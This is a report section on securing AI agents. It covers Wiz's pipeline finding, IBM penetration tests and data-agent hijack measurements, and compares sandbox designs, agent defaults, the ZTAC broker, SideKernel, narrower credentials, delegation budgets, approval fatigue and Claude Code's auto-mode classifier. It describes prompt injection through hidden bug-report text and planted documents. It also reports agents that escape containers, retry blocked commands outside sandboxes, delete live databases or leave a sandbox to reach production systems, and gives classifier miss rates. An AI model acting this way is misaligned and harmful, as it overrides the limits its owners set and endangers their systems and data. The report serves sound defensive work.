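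Pipelines are just as dangerous without agents. Wiz's researchers found that a mistake in the rules for starting builds let outsiders run code in the pipelines of several AWS repositories. From one pipeline, the researchers took a token with administrator rights over AWS's JavaScript software kit, which developers use to connect programs to AWS. The token also gave them control of related repositories, including three private ones. An attacker could have used it to put malicious code into the kit's next weekly release. Wiz estimates that 66% of cloud environments contain the kit, and AWS's own web console uses it as well.

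Wiz stopped there and reported the problem in August 2025. AWS corrected the rules within 48 hours. After checking its logs, AWS (2026) said that nobody else had used the flaw.

Agents could weaken one of the usual defences. AWS advises companies to build contributions automatically only if they come from trusted people. But if an outsider's text hijacks an agent that works under an engineer's account, the pipeline will treat the agent's code as the engineer's, so the outsider doesn't have to submit any code.

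### Two penetration tests

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tests that IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed commercial agent products.

The first product was an assistant that finds and fixes bugs reported on GitHub. When a repository's owner applies a tag to a bug report, the assistant reads the report, searches a copy of the code and suggests a fix. IBM's team had access to the product's code and tested the assistant in an isolated copy of the service. They assumed an attacker could read a repository and write bug reports, but couldn't change any code.

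Such an attacker could influence the proposed fix. When a false error report contradicted the code, the assistant often treated the report as correct. The attacker could also hide instructions in a part of the report that GitHub doesn't display, so even an owner who read it carefully wouldn't see them. The assistant replied in detail even when an attack failed, so an attacker could practise on their own repository before targeting someone else's.

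The attacker could then go beyond the repository. The developers had limited the assistant to a list of permitted commands, but some of these had little-known features that could start other programs. Eykholt and colleagues used these features to take control of the container that ran the assistant. From there they could reach cloud storage with copies of other repositories that used the service. Someone allowed only to file a bug report could therefore reach the code of people who had never seen the report.

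An owner who tagged a report could hardly consent to instructions that GitHub didn't show, but the developers had assumed that tagging it meant "consenting to any and all actions" by the agent. The company's monitoring also missed the attack, because the commands came from a trusted internal service.

The second product let customers build their own agents and give them tools written in Python. The attacker here was a customer with a legitimate account. In one test, the model identified the requested code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. Customers could also run their own code directly, without the model. Inside the container, the team found security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Data also remained there after a session ended, so one customer might have been able to read another's data.

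These tests show that two products that had been through a company's development and review process still let attackers get from an agent to the systems around it. Eykholt and colleagues don't say how many attempts they made or how often the attacks worked, and two products from 2025 can't show how common such weaknesses are now.

They also reviewed the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its user's computer. Its main session had no sandbox by default, and OpenClaw could change its own program and settings. In theory, a planted instruction could get it to switch off its own protections, which would leave the user exposed in later sessions too.

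### How far hijacks reached in data agents

In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks succeed and how far each one gets, which the penetration tests could not show. They studied data agents, which answer questions by searching databases and running analysis code. Fernhill might use one to find out which clinics cancel the most appointments.

The study covered four open-source systems and two commercial ones. Wang and colleagues devised 14 attack techniques and wrote 25 versions of each, or 350 attacks in all. They ran 3,075 tests, including repeat runs with different models. Some attacks came from outsiders who planted text in the data, and others from users who tried to get more than their permissions allowed.

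Six of the techniques were attempts to hijack the agent, which gave 150 cases per system. For the open-source systems, Wang and colleagues graded each case by how far any unauthorised effect reached.

| Furthest effect | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT | DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 59.3% | 63.3% to 76.7% |
| One response | 6.7% | 10.7% | 3.3% to 12.7% |
| Later turns of the session | 8.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% to 19.3% |
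| The agent's container or sandbox | 0% | 11.3% | 0% |
| The host machine, the network or files outside the agent's workspace | 9.3% | 0% | 2.7% to 4.7% |

Across all four systems, 187 of the 600 attempts had some effect. About half of these went no further than the session, meaning the agent kept following the attacker's instructions in later turns. Only 25 reached the last level, but some of those could set up scheduled tasks that would repeat the attacker's actions indefinitely.

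DB-GPT was the easiest of the four systems to hijack, but no attack on it reached the host because it runs code in a container. Fewer attacks on DataInterpreter succeeded, partly because it often failed to connect to the database, so many attacks never reached it. Of the 36 attacks that worked, 14 got to the last level. A company that compared only success rates would have preferred DataInterpreter, even though its failures were more dangerous.

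Wang and colleagues call this grade the blast radius, although it records how far each attack went, not everything it could have reached. It is also a poor measure of how much damage was done. An agent that revealed every patient's name in a single response would score lower than one that created an empty file on the host.

Changing the model roughly halved the rate at which attackers hijacked DB-GPT. They succeeded in 41% of cases with the original model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and in 21% to 23% with Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. The models were vulnerable to different attacks. For example, planting program code worked in 16% of cases with GPT-5.2 and 48% with Sonnet 4.6. The researchers fixed all their attacks in advance, so an attacker who adapted to a particular model would probably succeed more often.

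The commercial systems, tested in May 2026, resisted hijacking better. Only one of 150 attempts succeeded against Databricks' agent, and 18 of 125 against Google's BigQuery agent. Both were much easier to mislead than to hijack. When an attacker planted a document that contradicted the database or a genuine policy, the agents gave the answer the attacker wanted in 80% to 88% of cases. Narrower permissions wouldn't have prevented those wrong answers, because the agents had read only data they were allowed to read.

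## Sandboxes that limit files, programs and network

A container is one kind of sandbox, and one kept hijacks of the data agent DB-GPT from reaching the host computer. A sandbox applies the same limits to mistaken and malicious commands. How much it protects depends on what it shares with the host and which of the agent's tools it covers.

### Three levels of isolation

To open files or connect to the internet, programs must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks each request and carries it out. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper about a sandbox for Macs, distinguishes sandboxes that share the host's kernel from those that have their own.

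The lightest kind of sandbox is a set of rules that the host's kernel applies to a process and everything the process starts. macOS has a built-in system for this, called Seatbelt, and Linux sandboxes often use a program called bubblewrap. The process runs on the host's own file system, but the kernel blocks requests that break the rules.

A container gives a process its own set of files and network settings. Most of the host's files don't exist inside it. The container still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape.

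A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own stripped-down kernel. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, provides its disk, memory and network. An attacker who took over that kernel would still have to break out through the monitor.

An instruction planted in a support ticket could get a Fernhill agent to run a command that reads the laptop's cloud token and sends it to an unfamiliar website.

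| Isolation | Shared with the host | Reading the token | Sending it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on a process | Kernel and files | The host's kernel checks the file's path and refuses if a rule forbids reading it | The host's kernel blocks direct connections, and a filter refuses the unfamiliar address |
| Container | Kernel and any shared folders | The file doesn't exist inside the container | The container has no network connection, or a filter refuses the address |
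| MicroVM | Only shared folders and hardware | The small kernel finds no such file on the microVM's disk | The request has to leave through the host, where a filter can refuse it |

If the token is in the project folder and Fernhill shares that folder with the sandbox, the command can read the token in all three cases. A separate kernel protects against flaws in the host's kernel, but it doesn't protect files the company has chosen to share.

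Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but finds microVMs harder to compare with Seatbelt, because which is stronger depends on the attack. The levels can also overlap, since containers on a Mac usually run inside a Linux virtual machine and share its kernel rather than the Mac's.

### Default settings in four agents

Companies that make agents have chosen quite different defaults. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex, Cursor's *Run Modes*, and OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. The Codex settings date from June 2026 and the OpenClaw settings from July.

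| Agent | Is the sandbox on? | Where sandboxed commands can write | Network access in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No, the user has to turn it on | Working folder and a temporary folder | None until the user or an automated check approves an address |
| Codex on the user's computer | Yes | Project folder and temporary folders | Off |
| Cursor in its recommended mode | Yes, for terminal commands that can run in it | Project folder and temporary folders | Open to a built-in list of roughly 100 addresses |
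| OpenClaw | No, the user has to turn it on | A separate folder inside a container | Off |

Limits on writing files don't stop an agent from reading secrets. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read nearly the whole computer, which Anthropic says includes credential files. Cursor also allows reads outside the project, and its *sandbox.json reference* lists the folder that usually holds SSH keys as readable. Either agent could therefore read the cloud token on the Fernhill laptop, and only the network rules would keep the token from leaving the laptop.

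Both products offer stricter settings. In October 2026, Cursor added one that asks the user before the agent reads anything outside the project. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature that lets Codex users block access to files that commonly hold passwords.

A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Claude Code's sandbox applies to terminal commands, but its built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and some helper programs run with the user's full access. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default. Anthropic advises users who want a boundary around everything to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

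Some agents can also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, the settings determine whether the user decides on the retry, an automated check decides, or the command runs without review. Cursor uses an automated check for similar retries. Several of the accidents in 2025 and 2026 began with an agent looking for a way round an obstacle, so this feature should be configured carefully. Claude Code users and administrators can turn off these retries.

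Turning off the retry has a drawback, because some ordinary tools don't work in the sandbox. Anthropic says that most database tools can't connect from inside it, even to an approved address. A Fernhill engineer who wanted the agent to check the staging database might therefore put one script on a list of commands that run outside the sandbox. That script would have the engineer's full access, and if it were in the working folder, the agent could edit it before running it.

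OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the network policy the company applies to its own use of Codex. The policy allows expected addresses, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Separate machines at Stripe

Some companies keep agents off engineers' laptops. Stripe's *Minions*, an account from the payments company's engineering blog, describes coding agents that each start on a "devbox", the same type of development machine that Stripe's engineers use. Devboxes can't reach production resources or the internet, and Stripe says this is why it lets agents work there without asking for permission. Stripe prepares the machines in advance, so a new one is ready in ten seconds.

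Stripe merges more than 1,300 changes a week that are written entirely by agents and reviewed by people. That is good evidence that isolated agents can do useful work on a large scale. The figure doesn't include mistakes, so it can't show how much harm the isolation prevented.

The equivalent at Fernhill would be a machine with the code, fictional patient records, no cloud token and no route to the live database. If an agent deleted the wrong database there, the company would lose a few minutes. The agent's code would still reach the live website after a merge, so the review before merging would remain important.

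OpenAI's cloud version of Codex also runs on separate machines, in containers that OpenAI manages. It first installs the software a task needs, using the internet and any secrets the user has provided for setup. It then removes those secrets and, by default, disconnects the container from the internet before the agent starts. These steps wouldn't protect the secrets from an attack during setup, which is when BeyondTrust's researchers ran their commands.

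### Why ZTAC checks the file and not its name

Sandbox rules and approval prompts often identify files by name. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) argues that many attacks on coding agents succeed because a check approves a name but a later step acts on something else.

Suppose Fernhill requires approval before an agent reads `.env`, a file that commonly holds passwords. A repository could contain a link to `.env` named `notes.txt`. If the rule checked only the requested name, the agent could read `notes.txt` without approval, and the operating system would open `.env`. Windows folder links caused a similar mistake in the reported 48,000-file deletion, with no attacker involved.

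Commey finds the same problem elsewhere:

- **Commands:** A harness may allow a command because it normally only reads files, although one of its options can write them.
- **Repository settings:** Git can run other programs that a repository's own settings name.
- **Files for other tools:** An agent can leave a file in the project that the engineer's code editor later runs outside the sandbox.
- **Approvals:** A reviewer may approve reading one file, after which the agent changes the link so that the same name leads to another.

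Researchers at Wiz found six coding assistants that would write through a link in the project to a file in the user's home directory. The approval prompts showed the name of the link, so even a careful user could have approved a write to the wrong file.

Commey's prototype for macOS, ZTAC (Zero-Trust Agent Cells), assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. The agent runs in a sandbox where it can't read project files, start other programs or use the network. It can only send requests to a broker, a separate program that acts for it. If the agent asks to read `notes.txt`, the following happens:

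1. The broker checks the request's digital signature to confirm which agent sent it.
2. It follows the link, finds that the request would open `.env`, and notes that file's ID number in the file system.
3. It applies the rule for `.env` and holds the request for a reviewer.
4. The reviewer sees a request to read `.env`. An approval covers only this request and this file, works once and expires after ten minutes.
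5. The broker opens the file one folder at a time, refuses any link on the way, and checks that the ID number still matches. If someone has swapped the file, the read fails.
6. The broker records the decision and the result in a signed log.

Any program the broker starts runs under Seatbelt rules generated from the same policy. Otherwise the agent could get round a block on reading `.env` by writing a Python script to read it. These programs can't start other programs, partly so that none can keep running in the background and swap files during a later request.

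### What ZTAC stopped and what it broke

Commey wrote 74 attacks and ran them against ZTAC and several simpler set-ups. The attacks tried to read secrets, change protected files, run forbidden programs, send data out or misuse approvals. Commey judged each one by its effect, such as whether a planted secret turned up in a server's log.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for a reviewer |
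|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74 | 0 |
| List of permitted tools and commands | 66 | 0 |
| The same list with a sandbox around commands | 56 | 0 |
| ZTAC's broker, with no sandbox around the agent | 12 | 13 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 |

Full ZTAC blocked the other 58 attacks outright. The two that succeeded sent a secret to a permitted address, one by encoding it and the other by splitting it across two requests. The 14 attacks held for review count as contained because the reviewer in the test never approved them, though a tired engineer might have approved some.

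The fourth row shows why the agent itself needs a sandbox. Without one, it could bypass the broker and read files or open network connections directly, and all ten attacks of this kind succeeded.

Commey also recreated ten attacks that researchers had disclosed in 2025 and 2026 on commercial agents. ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review. The sandbox around commands stopped only four, mainly because the others wrote through a link or planted a harmful file in the project that a program outside the sandbox could run later.

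These results probably understate how well the sandboxes in current products work. Commey modelled the third set-up on such products but didn't test them. Eleven of the attacks that succeeded against it targeted signed requests and approvals, which the set-up lacked. It also left every project file writable, whereas Claude Code and Cursor stop sandboxed commands from changing some editor and git settings.

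ZTAC probably has undiscovered gaps as well. Commey found eight flaws while building and testing the prototype, and seven involved the confusion between names and objects that ZTAC was meant to prevent. In one, a reviewer approved reading a test certificate, and the agent then used the approval to read `.env`. Commey fixed all eight but kept finding new variations as the set of attacks grew.

ZTAC added little delay. A request that did nothing took 4.0 milliseconds, mostly because the broker saves a record to stop anyone from sending the same request again. Starting a program took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer than without ZTAC. Over 400 steps, the longer delay would add about seven seconds.

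The effect on ordinary work was more serious. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 individual operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven full workflows. It couldn't set up a Python virtual environment (which keeps one project's libraries separate from others), run a build that started another program, or use a git shortcut that saves all changed files at once. An agent can avoid the shortcut by listing the files first, but many build tools need to start other programs.

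Commey used one small Python project and scripted requests, so a company with different tools could lose more or fewer workflows. ZTAC is most promising for work that needs few programs and involves valuable secrets. Fernhill would have to try its own build under ZTAC before relying on it.

### SideKernel's virtual machine for Macs

SideKernel gives a coding agent a microVM on the developer's own Mac. Prasakis designed it to be convenient after surveying 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Among those who used agents, 26 (38%) were using a separate isolated environment and 35 had never used one. People who had tried one most often complained about networking and having to set up their tools again.

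The survey can't provide a reliable figure for all developers because Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts and Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in security. Use of separate environments may be lower among developers generally. However, seven of the 35 people who had never used one said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, so some people without a microVM or container had at least some protection.

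SideKernel's threat model treats the agent as an attacker with full control inside the microVM. Prasakis's "south boundary" protects the Mac and any files the user hasn't shared, while the "north boundary" is meant to stop data from leaving over the network and the agent from attacking other computers.

When a developer starts SideKernel, it creates a new microVM and shares the current project folder with it. The agent can change or delete anything in that folder, which Prasakis accepts as a risk. The agent needs the user's approval to get any other file from the Mac. Its login for Anthropic's model stays on the Mac, where a small program adds it to outgoing requests. If the user signs in from inside the microVM for the first time, the microVM holds the login, but only briefly.

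The network control is much cruder. A switch blocks all outgoing traffic except requests to Anthropic's model, with no way to permit chosen addresses. The switch kept Fernhill's agent from reaching the staging database, but turning it off let the agent reach any system that the laptop's connection and credentials allowed.

Prasakis, who built SideKernel, evaluated it and four other products with 23 checks for convenience features, such as pasting an image into the agent or keeping installed software after a restart. SideKernel and Docker's microVM product each passed 19, and the other three passed 12 each. Prasakis didn't measure how much the microVM slows the agent down or test whether an attacker could escape it, and nobody had carried out a formal security review. The case for SideKernel's security therefore rests on its design, mainly the separate kernel.

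### A valid token on an allowed connection

Even a perfect microVM can't stop an agent from misusing access that the company has given it. Suppose Fernhill runs its agent in a microVM and permits connections only to the model and the cloud provider, so that the agent can restart staging servers. The agent has the engineer's cloud token, which covers the whole account. It confuses two databases with similar names and sends a request to delete the live one:

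1. The microVM's kernel runs the command, which breaks no rule about files or programs.
2. The network filter checks the address and finds the cloud provider on the list. The request is encrypted, so the filter can't tell that it asks for a deletion.
3. The cloud provider checks the token, which is valid and covers the live database.
4. The cloud provider deletes the database.

Each check worked as designed. The microVM protected the engineer's laptop, but the live database was on the cloud provider's computers.

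Most of the sandboxes described here would have let this request through once Fernhill had approved the address. Claude Code's filter doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default. ZTAC's network rules also depend on the address, although Fernhill could require approval for every request to the cloud provider.

Fernhill might not have to approve the address. By default, Cursor allows requests to every address ending in `googleapis.com`, which it describes as a way to reach Google's cloud services. If Fernhill used Google Cloud, the default rules would let the deletion request through.

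Hiding a credential from the agent protects only against theft. Anthropic lets users give sandboxed commands a placeholder, which Claude Code's network filter replaces with the real credential in requests to approved addresses. A hijacked agent that sent the placeholder to a stranger would give away nothing useful. But if the agent asked the cloud provider to delete the live database, the filter would insert the real credential and the request would succeed.

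Blocking an address works much better when the task doesn't require access to it. The PocketOS agent deleted the live database with a request to Railway, which isn't on Cursor's current default list of allowed addresses. Under today's recommended settings, which Cursor introduced a month after the deletion, a sandboxed command couldn't have reached Railway. The agent could still have tried to run the command outside the sandbox, and an automated check would have had to catch it.

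In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their sandbox during testing and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A company estimating how far its agent could reach should count every service the sandbox permits and every credential the agent shares with other systems.

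## Narrower credentials, human approval and automated review

A sandbox that lets an agent reach the cloud provider won't stop it from deleting the wrong database with a valid token. A company therefore has to decide what its agent's credentials allow and which requests need approval.

### Four steps to a narrower credential

Fernhill's agent has been using the engineer's cloud token, so the first step is to give the agent its own account. Microsoft (2026), in guidance from July, recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, with a named owner and a stated purpose. Fernhill could then revoke the agent's access without locking out the engineer, and the cloud provider's log would show which of them made each request. Microsoft describes investigations that stall even with complete logs, because nobody has settled whether the agent was acting as itself or for a user.

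A separate account doesn't reduce the blast radius if Fernhill copies the engineer's permissions into it. The next step is to grant read access separately from write access. Microsoft describes how teams give an agent a broad role for reading data, later ask it to fix the problems it finds, and then grant more access than they intended. It suggests one role for gathering evidence and another for making changes, each limited to specific resources.

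*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows how far an agent's access can exceed what its task requires. An agent that summarises the open issues in one GitHub repository needs two read-only tools. A classic GitHub token can give it roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and covers every repository the user can access.

The third step is to issue a credential for one task and let it expire. GitHub offers apps a token that lasts an hour and covers only chosen repositories and permissions. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. A short lifetime makes a stolen token less useful, but it gives little protection against a mistake during the task, such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

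Finally, Fernhill can keep the secret away from the agent by using a credential broker, a separate program that holds the secret and contacts the service itself. The secret then never enters the conversation or a transcript. The broker has to check what the agent is asking for, because a broker that attached a powerful token to any request would be a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. Microsoft also wants each service to check the agent's role and scope again on every call, in case an earlier check was wrong.

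### Official guidance on agent identity

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States give similar advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and keeping a register of approved agents, so that services can refuse any agent that isn't on it. They also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts, because an attacker could exploit an approval that is no longer valid.

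The agencies go further than Microsoft by telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On that advice, Fernhill's agent probably shouldn't have access to live patient records, although the same document explains how to supervise agents that take high-impact actions.

Experts also disagree about how long an agent's identity should last. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes a short-lived identity tied to facts such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. A service would check these facts at every critical operation, so an altered agent would lose its access. Microsoft says most organisations keep the identity stable, which makes it easier to manage, and instead limit how long its permissions last.

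The US standards agency NIST agrees that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, linked to the person or system operating them, but its work on how to do this is at an early stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. In October, NIST was still publishing on the basic design, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST released its final general advice on protecting access tokens in September (NIST, 2026).

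### Two requests at Fernhill

Suppose a bug at Fernhill has stored some of one clinic's appointments an hour late. The agent investigating it has its own account, and its everyday role can only read staging logs. It starts by asking for last night's booking log:

1. The broker confirms which agent is asking and checks that its role covers the log.
2. The broker obtains a credential that can only read staging logs and expires in ten minutes.
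3. It fetches the log and gives the agent the text, but not the credential.
4. It records the agent's identity, the engineer it is working for, the role, the log and the time.

Nobody has to approve this request. If text in the log tricked the agent into trying to delete the staging database, the broker would block the deletion because the agent's role doesn't allow it.

The agent finds the bug and proposes moving 40 appointments in the live database back by an hour. This request takes a different path:

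1. The agent sends the broker the exact database command.
2. The agent's everyday role doesn't cover the live database, so the broker holds the request.
3. The broker counts the rows that the command would change. It shows an engineer the count, the command and the name of the database.
4. The engineer approves the command. The approval works once, for that command only.
5. The broker obtains a credential that can edit the appointments table but can't delete it or reach the backups. It runs the approved command.
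6. The broker discards the credential and records the result with the engineer's approval.

The row count could help the engineer catch a serious mistake. If the agent had left the clinic's name out of its command, the count might be 90,000 instead of 40.

The credential in the fifth step permits more than the engineer approved, because databases commonly grant permission to edit a whole table, not to run one particular command. If the agent held that credential, it could change every appointment until the credential expired. The broker limits the agent to the approved change.

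### Delegation between agents

An agent may start other agents, called helpers, to handle parts of a job. *Bounded Agents* sets out rules for how much authority each helper receives from the agent that started it.

Every agent has a scope, which lists the resources and classes of data it may use and the types of action it may take. A helper agent gets only what is in both its parent's scope and the scope for its own role. The scope also lists forbidden combinations, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company. A helper inherits all of its parent's prohibitions and may have more.

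Each agent also has a budget for the total impact of its actions. Before the work begins, someone gives each resource a score between 0 and 1 for how much damage its misuse could do. A helper's maximum blast radius contains every resource r that meets two conditions:

- The helper's scope includes r.
- score(r) ≤ budget ceiling − budget already spent

A helper's ceiling can't be higher than its parent's, and its spending starts from its parent's total. Suppose Fernhill's main agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has spent 0.3, leaving 0.7. It starts a helper with a ceiling of 0.6. The 0.3 already spent counts against that ceiling, so the helper has 0.3 left. An engineer has carelessly included all four resources below in both agents' scopes.

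| Resource | Score | Within the main agent's reach? | Within the helper's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging logs | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Staging database | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Live appointments table | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Backups | 0.9 | No | No |

*Bounded Agents* proves that a helper's reach always lies within its parent's, because the helper can't have a resource in its scope that its parent lacks, or more remaining budget than its parent. The same holds if the helper starts a helper of its own. The reach doesn't have to shrink at each step, however, since a parent could pass on everything it has.

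The budget's practical value depends on the scores being accurate. The proof assumes that every agent uses the same score for a given resource, but not that the score is correct. If someone at Fernhill scored the backups at 0.05 by mistake, the helper still couldn't reach anything its parent couldn't, but the budget would let both reach the backups.

The proof also covers only a single chain of agents. If the main agent had 0.7 of budget left and started three helpers that could each separately use 0.3, together they could use 0.9. Fernhill would need all three to draw on one shared budget.

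To test the full system, *Bounded Agents* inserted an attacker's action directly into an agent's run, as if the attacker already controlled the model. The benchmark covered office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. Without the system, 75% to 100% of attempts to send out data or money succeeded, depending on the type of task, and with it none did. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that destroy something, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that alter something.

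These results depended on a complete list of forbidden combinations. In a separate benchmark, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. The system also failed to stop 60.4% of attacks that needed only a single permitted action. It would not stop a Fernhill agent from moving the wrong clinic's appointments if the agent had permission to edit the table. All the tests used artificial tasks, so they can't show how well the system would work in a real company.

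### Elastic least privilege

Under *Bounded Agents*, an agent's scope can't grow during a session. If Fernhill's agent might need to edit the live table, its scope has to include that permission from the start. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent should instead begin with little authority and borrow more as its plan develops. They call this elastic least privilege, and it has four limits:

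- The baseline is the small set of permissions that the agent always has.
- The envelope is the most it can borrow unless its owner changes the policy.
- The ceiling forbids some combinations outright, including the three properties in Meta's Agents Rule of Two.
- The budget limits how much the agent can borrow and for how long. It refills over time.

Each borrowed permission uses some of the agent's budget every minute. The agent can return a permission early to save budget; otherwise, the permission expires automatically. More powerful permissions use budget faster, and the rate for everything borrowed rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination.

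Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that fixes a failing build in a public GitHub repository. The base price is 1 unit a minute for reading code and 3 for writing it. The agent has already read public bug reports, which are untrusted, so its session has one of the three properties in Meta's rule. This multiplies prices by 1.5, so reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository would give the session a second property and raise the multiplier to 3. Read and write access together would cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

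In the example, the agent reads the code first, then takes write access for six minutes and gives it up. The whole task uses 93 units. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

The example also includes an attack, in which a planted instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The ceiling blocks publication because the session already contains untrusted text and private data. The agent borrows read access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it. The owner then receives a single request for 22 more, which looks very odd for a task meant to summarise bug reports. Even so, the agent has access to private code for up to 18 minutes.

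Nobody has tested this system with real agents. Parkinson and colleagues simulated the example with prices they chose for illustration, and they acknowledge that a model might ignore the prices or save budget by failing to finish its work. They cite an experiment in which six of eleven agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. The experiment shows that agents need some kind of restraint, but not that prices would provide it.

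The ceiling and the budget don't depend on how the model behaves. But they only work if the component that issues permissions controls every route the agent could use, and a forgotten token in a settings file would bypass it. The ceiling can also block legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository after reading bug reports, which an owner would have to approve as an exception.

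Even brief write access to Fernhill's live table may last too long. Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding any permission whose misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval each time it is used.

### Why people approve by habit

An approval gate has to control whether the action happens. Jarmak contrasts an effective gate with an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the agent. If Fernhill's agent asks "OK to run this?" but already holds the credential, the review is only advisory. The broker makes the gate effective because the command can't run without the engineer's approval.

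The engineer also has to read the request. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But approving dozens of harmless commands gives people little reason to read the next one closely.

Anthropic found stronger evidence in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on a coding task in a test environment, and the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

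The testers may have been less careful than engineers would be with their own company's database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, the drop during a session fits the idea that people approve by habit, and a real engineer may see many more than 50 prompts in a day.

Some users avoid prompts altogether. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off.

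Human approval might work better if agents asked for it less often and about larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of this gap may reflect objections unrelated to safety, but it suggests that users do read the plans.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. *Bounded Agents* does this by rating each action for how irreversible it is, how much it could affect and how sensitive the data is, then adding the ratings using weights chosen in advance. An action that scores above a set threshold needs approval. Under sensible settings, reading a staging log would score well below the threshold, and editing live appointments would exceed it.

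Parkinson and colleagues recommend describing a request to the engineer with facts from a trusted system, such as the task and the permissions involved, rather than the agent's own explanation, because an attacker who has hijacked the agent could write a reassuring one.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Anthropic designed it partly around internal incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. A third agent, asked to "cancel my job", tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

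When the agent proposes an action, auto mode handles it as follows:

1. It allows actions that only read or search files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo through version control.
2. It sends most other actions, including terminal commands, to the classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands.
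3. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
4. If it would block the action, it considers the case again, this time reasoning at length before it decides.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user. If no user is available, the run ends.

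Hiding command results from the classifier protects it from instructions planted in those results, but also removes useful context. Anthropic notes that if an agent refers to a job by its ID number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up. A database ID could cause the same problem if the user's messages didn't show whether it belonged to staging or production.

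Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| Measure | Quick decision only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The longer second check removes most false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. An agent that took 400 harmless actions would face fewer than two mistaken blocks on average. The 17% miss rate is much less certain because it comes from only 52 cases. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

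In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier could treat this as permission to overwrite the code's history, which the user never mentioned.

The effect on risk could still be large. At a rate of one harmful action per 2,000 steps, a 400-step run had an 18% chance of doing harm. If the classifier missed 17% of harmful actions and blocked the rest, the chance would fall to about 3%. This assumes that a blocked agent doesn't find another harmful route.

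Later tests were more favourable. When Anthropic gave auto mode the dangerous commands from its experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of them, and its performance didn't decline over long sessions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with artificial cases. After Anthropic made changes, the miss rate in these tests fell from 12% to 7%.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. Fernhill could use auto mode to supervise the agent's work in staging and keep the broker's approval step for the live database.

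### Amazon's peer-review rule

After the outage involving its Kiro agent, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". A second person might have noticed that the engineer's role was too broad, or that deleting the environment was a bad idea. But Amazon did not say in its statement what the reviewer checks, and that largely determines what the rule can prevent.

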